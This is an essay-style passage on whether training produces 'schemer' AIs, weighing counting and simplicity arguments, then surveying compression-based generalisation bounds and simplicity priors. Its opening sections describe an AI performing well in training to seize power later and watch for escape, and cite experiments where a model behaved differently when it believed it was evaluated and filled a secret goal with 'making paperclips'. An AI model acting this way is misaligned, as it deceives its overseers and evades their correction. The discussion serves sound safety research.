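An advanced AI might perform well in training because it has the goals its developers intended, or because good performance helps it gain power later for some other purpose. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, calls the second kind of AI a schemer. He estimates about a 25% chance that standard training methods would produce a schemer, if the model is goal-directed, understands how it is being trained, and is somewhat above human level.

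Carlsmith's basic reason for concern is a counting argument. If performing well in training is a good strategy for gaining power, then a wide variety of goals would lead a model to do it. The goals of non-schemers that perform well are much more specific. Because there are so many more ways to be a schemer, training might well produce one. A related argument is that a schemer's goal can be very simple, because almost any goal will do, whereas the intended goal may be complicated. Carlsmith gives this simplicity argument little independent weight.

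Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks never generalise. They consider a network trained on 992 of the 100 million addition problems with numbers of up to four digits. There are 19,999 possible sums, so about $10^{430{,}096{,}561}$ functions fit the training set. Almost all of them are wrong on nearly every other problem, yet real networks generalise. Belrose and Pope trace the mistake to the principle of indifference, which gives every possibility the same probability. They estimate the chance that scheming arises spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less.

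This objection is decisive against a count of functions because random weights produce some functions vastly more often than others, as the seven-bit networks illustrate. But the argument for scheming does not need to count every function equally. A commenter on the essay, drawing on a reply by the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger, argued for counting complete specifications, such as strings of bits. A simpler function fixes fewer bits, so more strings specify it. This count predicts that networks will generalise, and it could still favour schemers.

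Belrose and Pope also parody the simplicity argument, reasoning that training should favour an overfitted network that returns a constant outside its training set, because this is simpler than adding correctly. This parody is weaker because the network would still have to store the 992 training answers. That takes about 14,200 bits, and more with every added example, while the expression `a+b` takes 24 bits. A schemer also fits the training data without the intended rule, but it does not have to store its training behaviour, because it can work out in each case what its developers want to see.

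Carlsmith prefers a looser version of the counting argument. There seem to be many ways for training to produce a schemer, so the possibility deserves substantial weight until someone explains why training would avoid it. He admits that this argument is not especially principled. Belrose and Pope reply that researchers once had the same intuition about overfitting and were wrong. That is a fair reason to distrust the intuition, but it doesn't explain why training would avoid producing a schemer.

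Their other objection is that an AI may not have a separate goal for training to fill in at random. They see a goal as a way of describing patterns of behaviour, which come from the training data. The persona results partly support each side. One internal direction can change behaviour across many unrelated topics, so the behaviour is more unified than a collection of separate habits. But the direction comes from pretraining text, not from a random draw from a space of possible goals.

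### How large is the saving?

Suppose a model already represents about a million concepts, and a goal is a 20-bit pointer to one of them. If only one concept gives the intended goal and half of them would lead to scheming, schemer goals outnumber the intended one by about $2^{19}$ to one. We can also describe this advantage as simplicity, because specifying "any goal in the first half of the list" takes one bit instead of 20, and a saving of 19 bits is again a factor of $2^{19}$. The counting and simplicity arguments are therefore the same, as the commenter also maintained, and adding them together counts the advantage twice.

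Carlsmith expects schemers and non-schemers alike to represent concepts such as honesty and human values in detail. A schemer therefore saves only on pointing to a goal, and this saving is small compared with the size of the model. He guesses that the disadvantage of a schemer's extra reasoning substantially outweighs the saving, since a schemer has to work out that good performance serves its goal and watch for chances to escape.

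Whether 19 bits is small depends on how training turns bits into probabilities. If training sampled networks in proportion to $2^{-\text{length}}$, a 19-bit advantage would mean odds of about 500,000 to one in favor of scheming, however large the rest of the model was. If the extra reasoning added 40 bits, the odds would become about two million to one against it. Neither the 19 bits nor the 40 bits was measured, and a small error in either number would change the conclusion. Trained networks probably do not follow this rule exactly, as Belrose and Scherlis later argued in their work on the volume of weight space.

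The extra reasoning also takes time, because a schemer has to think about its strategy as well as its task. Kolmogorov complexity measures a program's length and ignores its running time, but a prior that favours speed would penalise the schemer. The commenter accepts this point but thinks the penalty may be tiny, because an AI powerful enough to be dangerous already has the ability to plan and deceive, and scheming would not require it to gain that ability. Carlsmith would presumably reply that using an ability still takes time, and he suggests that developers could increase the penalty by putting models under time pressure.

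### Evidence from small networks

Belrose and Pope argue that what researchers know about inductive bias counts against scheming. Networks favour low-frequency functions, but a schemer has to change its behaviour drastically when subtle cues indicate that it could escape. They add that deep networks behave like collections of shallower ones, which would make long chains of if-then reasoning hard to carry out.

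The frequency bias is well supported for small networks, but there it concerns raw inputs such as bits or coordinates. A pretrained model works with learned features, and changing only a few words of the prompt can change those features a great deal. Marks and colleagues describe an experiment by Hua and colleagues, who trained a language model on documents stating that it adds type hints (notes on what kind of data a program expects) only during evaluations. The model then added them when it was told, or could work out, that it was being evaluated. This behaviour came from deliberate training, so it is not evidence that models scheme by default, but it does suggest that a network can act on the difference between a test and real use. The argument from depth is also weaker for reasoning models, which can write out a chain of steps instead of computing it in one pass.

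CoinRun gives more reason for optimism. A reader of the essay pointed out that an astronomical number of strange policies would fit levels in which 2% of the coins are randomly placed, yet the agents learned to go for the coin. Training therefore does not generally produce an arbitrary goal that happens to fit. But varied training helped because the wrong goal led to mistakes on some of the new levels. A successful schemer would make no such mistakes, since it would behave as intended whenever it believed it was in training. CoinRun agents cannot do this, so the experiment is little evidence about whether more variation would remove a schemer's goal. Carlsmith notes that training could still help before a model understands its situation, because it then penalises a schemer's goal whenever pursuing that goal reduces reward.

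If pretraining determines which goals are easy for a model to learn, as it seems to do for personas, then the easiest goals are those familiar from its pretraining text. This would favour helpfulness, which is easy to describe and common in text, but also the stock villains of science fiction. Marks and colleagues wrote the opening of a response for Claude Opus 4, in which it reasoned privately about a secret goal that it must not reveal, and left the goal blank. The model filled in "making paperclips", a standard example from writing about dangerous AI. They consider it extremely implausible that anything in its later training had rewarded that goal. The result suggests that a model might take a goal from its pretraining text if later training left the choice open. It is not evidence that the model was scheming, because the opening they wrote had already given it a secret to keep.

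## Whether simplicity can explain generalisation without assumptions about the task

Earlier training seems to influence which rules a network finds simple, and the benefit of preferring simple rules varies from task to task. But a defender of a general simplicity bias can point to a theorem that holds on every task. It guarantees that any function with a short description that fits enough training examples will have low error on new inputs. However, someone has to choose the language in which the descriptions are written.

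### Deriving the description-length bound

Suppose that before seeing any data we choose a code, which gives each function $h$ its own string of $K(h)$ bits. We require a prefix code, in which no string is the beginning of another. If we toss a coin until the results spell out one of the strings, the string for $h$ comes up with probability $2^{-K(h)}$. Only one string can come up, so these probabilities add up to at most 1:

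$$\sum_h 2^{-K(h)} \le 1$$

Now take a single function with error $R(h)$ on new inputs and error $\hat R(h)$ on $n$ independent training examples. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, the training error is too low by more than $\epsilon$ with probability at most $e^{-2n\epsilon^2}$. We allow each function a failure probability of $\delta\,2^{-K(h)}$, so functions with longer strings get a smaller allowance. Setting the two expressions equal gives

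$$\epsilon = \sqrt{\frac{K(h)\ln 2 + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}}{2n}}$$

The allowances add up to at most $\delta$, so with probability at least $1-\delta$, every function's error on new inputs is at most its training error plus this square root. Wilson cites this bound with $P(h) = 2^{-K(h)}$.

This bound holds for all functions at once, so it holds for whichever one training selects. With $K = 8{,}000$, $n = 50{,}000$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the square root is about 0.24. A function that takes one kilobyte to describe and fits all 50,000 examples therefore has an error of at most 24% on new inputs, with 95% confidence. Raising the confidence to 99.9999% hardly changes this bound.

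Longer descriptions make the bound much weaker. It becomes useless once the square root reaches 1, at about 144,000 bits. The small Inception network from the random-label experiment has 1.65 million weights, which take about 53 million bits at 32 bits each and give a bound of 19. The theorem can help to explain such a network's generalisation only if someone finds a much shorter description of the network.

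### Compressing image classifiers

Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization*, obtained short descriptions by training only a few numbers. They wrote the weights as

$$\theta = \theta_0 + Pw$$

where $\theta_0$ is the random starting point, $P$ is a fixed random matrix and $w$ is a list of $d$ trainable numbers. Anyone with the random seed can regenerate $\theta_0$ and $P$, so only $w$ needs describing. Lotfi and colleagues rounded each of its entries to one of $L$ levels, which they also learned, and gave common levels shorter codes. If the levels carry $H$ bits of information per entry on average, the total is at most

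$$\lceil dH \rceil + L\,(16 + \lceil \log_2 d \rceil) + 2 \ \text{bits}$$

For example, 1,000 entries with eight levels and $H = 2$ take 2,210 bits. The smallest descriptions behind their best bounds took 0.38 kilobytes for handwritten digits and 46.3 kilobytes for ImageNet.

The table gives upper limits on the error in per cent, at 95% confidence. They come from Olivier Catoni's tighter version of the theorem. The last column is for networks that started from weights trained on the dataset in brackets.

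| Dataset | Guessing | Best earlier bound | Lotfi and colleagues | With pretraining |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | 90 | 21.7 | 11.6 | 9.0 (SVHN) |
| Fashion-MNIST | 90 | 46.5 | 32.8 | 28.2 (CIFAR-10) |
| CIFAR-10 | 90 | 89.9 | 58.2 | 35.1 (ImageNet) |
| CIFAR-100 | 99 | 100 | 94.6 | 81.3 (ImageNet) |
| ImageNet | 99.9 | 96.5 | 93.5 | not run |

These guarantees are valid but loose. Inception's actual error on CIFAR-10 was about 11%, far below the guaranteed maximum of 58.2%. An ordinary test gives a much tighter guarantee, since 10,000 held-out images determine a network's error to within about 1.2 percentage points. But a test doesn't explain the error it measures. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) illustrates this with two adaptors (small sets of extra weights for a language model), one of a thousand bits and one of a million.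 If both make the same number of errors on held-out data, the test gives them the same guarantee.

Lotfi and colleagues lowered the CIFAR-10 bound to 16.6% by using part of the training data to choose the code. They found that almost all the learning then happened during that choice, so the bound became little more than a held-out test. They therefore consider only codes chosen without the data to be explanatory. The improvement from pretraining has a similar limitation. The code describes only the change from the pretrained weights, so the bound doesn't explain how the network got those weights.

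The better evidence that compression is related to generalisation comes from experiments that damage the data. Lotfi and colleagues compared a convolutional network with a fully connected one, each with 500,000 weights. On CIFAR-10, the convolutional network was more compressible. Shuffling the pixels made it much less compressible, and the upper bound on its error became worse than that of the fully connected network, which does not depend on how the pixels are arranged. When they shuffled the labels instead, no setting gave either network a bound below 100%.

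The pixel result also shows how much the code depends on the architecture. If every image's pixels are rearranged in the same way, undoing the rearrangement takes a list of 1,024 positions, or about 8,800 bits. A program in a general programming language could store that list once and then reuse the program for ordinary images, but a convolutional network has no similarly short instruction for undoing the rearrangement.

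Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, doubt that these bounds explain generalisation even on ordinary images. Rounding makes the compressed network misclassify many training images, and its training error grows towards its test error as the dataset gets larger. Much of the bound therefore consists of errors that an uncompressed network would not make. On both MNIST and CIFAR-10, the description length stays almost constant as they add data.

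I expect the length to stay about the same if $d$ is fixed, because it is then roughly $dH$. Lotfi and colleagues instead chose $d$ to suit each dataset.

The objection about training errors is harder to answer, because the guarantee covers the compressed network, not the more accurate one people would use. Zhang and Louis prefer the bound based on $P(S)$, the probability that random weights fit the training labels, which Louis helped develop in the Boolean experiments. This bound ranked MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 correctly by difficulty. But they calculated $P(S)$ with a Gaussian process, so the bound cannot reflect the features a real network learns.

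### Compressing language models

Researchers first applied this approach to language models by treating each document as one training example. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023) reports meaningful bounds for models with over 800 million parameters. However, *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (2024) points out that the compressed models, which were variants of GPT-2, wrote ungrammatical text. It counts tokens instead of documents, which provides far more data points, and gives bounds for models with up to 70 billion parameters.

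Lotfi and colleagues found that their bounds favoured small networks, although larger ones usually generalise better. In *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025) later found tighter bounds for larger models when training data grew in proportion to parameters. The bounds were tighter because the larger models had less variable losses and lost less accuracy when their weights were rounded.

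Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026), in *Requential Coding*, found a code whose length does not depend directly on the number of parameters. It modifies prequential coding, which Marty and colleagues used to measure the complexity of features. Prequential coding has to transmit the exact training data, including the unpredictable part from which a model learns nothing. Requential coding avoids this cost with two models, a student to be compressed and a teacher trained on real data:

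1. The student generates candidate batches of training data, using random numbers that the receiver can reproduce.
2. The teacher selects one candidate, by a rule that makes the selected batches follow the teacher's own distribution.
3. The sender transmits the candidate's number, and both sides train their copies of the student on that batch.

If $P_t$ is the student's distribution at step $t$ and $Q_t$ is the teacher's, the total length is approximately

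$$L \approx \sum_t \mathrm{KL}(Q_t \,\|\, P_t)$$

where KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence in bits. When student and teacher agree, a step costs almost nothing, however unpredictable the data are. The receiver never needs the teacher.

For language models trained with a compute-optimal amount of data, Qiu and colleagues report a description length of about one bit per parameter. At 20 training tokens per parameter, the square root in the simple formula is about 0.13, compared with 0.26 at four bits per parameter. This is only an illustration, because neighbouring tokens are not independent and the real bounds allow for that. Their bounds for billion-parameter models are better than those from four-bit rounding, even assuming that rounding the weights does not reduce accuracy. They also found that among models with the same loss, larger ones had shorter descriptions.

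This is much better evidence than a bound for a model that cannot write a sentence. But the guarantee still applies to the student, and the receiver must already have its architecture, starting weights and training procedure. A function has a short code if this particular learner can learn it easily. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), which covers models rewarded for answers a program can check, assumes even more shared knowledge because its code describes only the change from the pretrained weights.

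### The case for one code

If every learner has its own code, a general simplicity prior might seem impossible. The best theoretical reply uses a universal machine $U$, which can run any program. Let $V$ be a specialised code that a computer can decode. A program for $U$ can consist of a decoder for $V$ followed by the string that $V$ assigns to $h$, so

$$K_U(h) \le K_V(h) + c_V$$

where $c_V$ is roughly the length of the decoder and does not depend on $h$.

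Suppose the specialised code needs 8,000 bits and the universal code needs another 10,000 for the decoder. Using the universal code then raises the bound from 0.24 to 0.35 with 50,000 examples, but only from 0.024 to 0.035 with five million. Someone who doesn't know which specialised code suits a task can therefore use the universal one and lose little if data are plentiful.

Goldblum and colleagues' experiments on tabular data and number sequences suggest that real networks have a bias of roughly this kind. Wilson builds on this work. According to Sterkenburg and colleagues, he holds that a learner can fit noise and still generalise on real data if it combines a flexible set of functions, a loss that penalises poor fit, and a preference for simple functions among those that fit.

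The experiments make it plausible that one network can serve many domains. They don't show that its code is close to a universal one, and networks' difficulty with parity is a reason to doubt that it is. The number sequences were also simple relative to the operations the expressions could use.

### Any function can have a short code

Any prefix code can be modified to describe any chosen function $f^*$ in one bit. The new code uses the string 0 for $f^*$ and a 1 followed by the old string for every other function. If $f^*$ is a table of 50,000 random labels from ten classes, its description shrinks from about 166,000 bits to one, while every other function's description grows by only one bit.

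The invariance theorem bounds the effect of changing the universal machine by a constant, but that constant can be as large as the longest description anyone cares about. In this example, translating the new code into the old one requires a copy of the table, so the constant is about 166,000 bits. The theorem is reassuring only if we restrict ourselves to machines that are easy to describe in terms of each other, and we need a reason for choosing that group.

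The bound on test error still holds despite this trick, because we have to choose $f^*$ before seeing the labels. The chance that a table chosen in advance matches 50,000 random labels is one in $10^{50{,}000}$. Any code can also give short strings to only a tiny fraction of labellings. At most $2^{8{,}000}$ functions can have strings of 8,000 bits or fewer, and 50,000 inputs have $2^{50{,}000}$ possible two-way labellings, so these functions can exactly fit at most one labelling in $2^{42{,}000}$. If a code chosen in advance compresses real labels this well, luck is not a credible explanation, and the code must match some structure in the data.

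The philosopher Nelson Goodman posed a related problem that data cannot solve. An object is "grue" if it is green and someone examines it before 2050, or if it is blue and nobody does. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. "All emeralds are green" seems simpler than "all emeralds are grue" because the definition of grue mentions a date. But a language could instead have basic words for grue and for "bleen", which swaps the two colours. In that language, the definition of green would mention the date, because an object is green if it is grue and someone examines it before 2050, or if it is bleen and nobody does.

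Translating between the two languages takes only a short rule, so the constant is small. Examining more emeralds before 2050 doesn't help the learner choose between green and grue, because both hypotheses fit all of them. The bound doesn't help either, because it covers only new examples from the same distribution as the training data, and the hypotheses disagree only outside that distribution. A preference for green over grue therefore has to come from the learner's language.

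Counting parameters has the same weakness. Sterkenburg and colleagues give the example of the curves $\sin(\alpha x)$, which have only one adjustable parameter, $\alpha$, but unlimited capacity. For any number of points, one can choose their positions so that every pattern of positive and negative signs across them is matched by the curve for some value of $\alpha$.

### Simple classes and simple functions

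In an August 2026 paper, Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that the meaning of "simplicity" has changed in explanations of deep learning. In the classical theorems, it means the low capacity of a whole class of functions, which keeps training error close to error on new inputs. In the newer explanations, training selects a simple individual function from a very complex class. They know of no comparable theorem for individual functions, and conclude that the word "simplicity" makes a substantive assumption look like a familiar principle.

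A simple class can consist entirely of complicated functions. Suppose we choose 1,000 random tables before seeing any data. With 50,000 examples, every table's training error is probably within about one percentage point of its true error. The description-length bound gives the same answer, because ten bits are enough to identify one table out of 1,000. The guarantee comes from the small number of candidates and doesn't require the tables themselves to be simple.

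The classical guarantee also makes no assumptions about the task, while the new explanation does. Under the classical guarantee, training error is informative whatever the task, so if none of the 1,000 tables is any good, their training errors will be high. Getting a low error still requires a class that suits the task. The new explanation concerns functions that all have zero training error, so it works only if some of them are better than others for reasons that the training data cannot show.

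Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that compression bounds are not a counterexample, even though they apply to individual functions. In their view, the bounds are tight only if the functions that fit the data have short descriptions under the chosen code, which is an assumption about the learning problem. Lotfi and colleagues make this assumption when they say that real datasets contain a "tremendous amount of structure".

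This reply is right about explanation but underrates the bounds a little. One can test whether a particular dataset is compressible by trying to compress it, rather than assuming that it is. If the attempt fails, the bound is vacuous, which is as clear a warning as a high training error. Sterkenburg and colleagues themselves observe that the theorem Wilson uses is essentially a classical one that supports trading fit for simplicity. But a successful compression does not explain why the code suited the data.

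The bounds also don't easily explain why networks that fit noisy labels exactly can still predict well, the observation that began the debate. Suppose someone flips 10% of 50,000 binary labels at random, and an 8,000-bit rule predicts the original labels perfectly. The rule has a training error of 10% and an error bound of about 34%. A function that also reproduces the flipped labels needs about 23,500 more bits to record them, which raises its bound to about 47%, barely better than guessing. The theorem therefore gives little reason to expect a network that memorises the noise to predict well.

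### Three ways to justify the bias

Sterkenburg and colleagues consider three ways to fill the gap, without endorsing any of them. One is that the world is simple. The philosopher Eddy Keming Chen proposes, as a basic principle of reasoning, that simpler propositions are more likely to be laws of nature. If he is right, a simplicity bias suits data from any domain. But the claim is very strong, and using the success of neural networks as evidence for it would be circular, since the claim is supposed to explain that success.

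Datasets may also be simple because of how people make them. People decide what to photograph, which categories to use and which examples to discard. These choices might leave patterns that are easy to find, even if nobody intended them. This is plausible for collections like CIFAR-10, where each picture belongs to one of ten distinct classes, but less so for internet text, which people mostly wrote for other purposes and which developers collect in bulk.

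The most modest option is to justify the bias separately in each domain. Teney and colleagues' finding that ReLU networks suit images better than tabular data gives this option some support. But simplicity is then no longer a general principle of learning, and in some domains the useful bias may not be towards simplicity.

### What makes images learnable

In *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions*, Batterman and Woodward (2025) develop an explanation of this local kind for image classification. They accept that gradient descent is probably biased towards functions of low norm, but point out that this doesn't explain why such functions generalise. Classical theory allows the data to have any distribution, including ones that make learning hopeless. Real images have very particular distributions, and they argue that any explanation has to include those distributions.

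Their first example is a set of photographs of trees, rocks and a stream that Ruderman and Bialek took in a New Jersey park in the 1990s. The researchers broke the brightness of the images into waves and measured how much of the variation came from each spatial frequency $k$:

$$S(k) = \frac{A}{k^{2-\eta}}$$

$A$ reflects the overall contrast, and $\eta$ is a correction to the exponent. If $\eta$ is zero, doubling the frequency cuts the power of each wave to a quarter. But a two-dimensional image has four times as many waves between $2k$ and $4k$ as between $k$ and $2k$, so each doubling of frequency contributes the same total power. The statistics therefore look the same at every magnification. White noise, which has equal power at all frequencies, lacks this property.

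Batterman and Woodward add other regularities of images. Brightness usually changes slowly within an object and abruptly at its edge. Groups of three or more pixels have correlations that cannot be detected from pairs alone, and these correlations help to separate classes. Few pictures are ambiguous, for example between a cat and a dog. Batterman and Woodward argue that networks are well suited to detecting such structure and can fail on data without it.

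The shuffled-pixel experiment is consistent with this. The convolutional network lost its advantage after a fixed rearrangement of the pixels, which preserves all the information in an image but destroys the slow variation between neighbouring pixels. However, the argument from smoothness has a gap, because brightness that changes slowly across an image does not imply a classifier whose output changes slowly from image to image, or the reverse. The scarcity of ambiguous pictures is more directly relevant, because it leaves room for a classifier's output to change slowly between the classes. For a kernel method, one could test the match directly by computing the task-model alignment.

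A referee suggested that any useful feature of the data could instead count as a restriction on the functions that a network can effectively learn. That would correctly describe the network's bias but wouldn't explain why the bias works on photographs and not on arbitrary data. If Batterman and Woodward are right, no ranking of functions can explain generalisation by itself, because its success depends on statistics that the data might not have had. A single ranking could still work in many domains. According to Sterkenburg and colleagues, Batterman and Woodward leave open whether the same scaling occurs in data other than images.

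### A general bias with structured data

A defender of a general simplicity bias can accept almost all of this. The claim would then be that networks prefer simple functions and that the tasks people care about usually have simple solutions. *Deep learning as program synthesis* (Furman, 2026) offers a version of this view, suggesting that networks succeed because training in effect searches for compact algorithms built from reusable parts. The ideal version of such a search is Solomonoff induction, which considers every program that fits the data and gives shorter programs more weight. No computer can carry it out, but gradient descent might reach similar solutions by other means.

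Besides the circuit for modular addition, Furman cites work by Chris Olah and colleagues on InceptionV1, an image classifier. They found a unit that responds to dog heads and traced its inputs to units for eyes, snouts, fur and tongues. The network also reuses its edge detectors for wheels, faces and buildings. A network that stored a separate template for every object would not need to share parts this way.

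This is good evidence that networks can learn algorithms with reusable parts, but weaker evidence that they prefer the shortest ones. Furman says the examples do not establish a consistent bias towards simplicity. In a later discussion, he agreed that the map from weights to functions strongly favours simple functions, but warned against making this claim a tautology.

Furman expects tasks to have suitable solutions because of the physical Church-Turing thesis, which holds that a computer can simulate any physical process to any accuracy. The thesis implies that a program exists but not that it is short, because even a table of random labels is computable. The claim that real tasks have short solutions therefore needs its own evidence. The compression results provide some, since the labels of photographs, click records and flight delays were all compressible.

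The two-part claim may well be enough to explain why similar networks work in so many domains. But it is an assumption about tasks, so anyone who relies on it accepts the main point made by Sterkenburg and colleagues. It also needs a measure of simplicity that doesn't depend on what networks learn. Otherwise, "real tasks are simple" would mean only that networks can learn them. Simon and colleagues, in their 2026 survey of deep learning theory, treat the right measure of complexity as an open problem. They also note that nobody has found a simple description of the distributions training examples come from, even though researchers can inspect every example.
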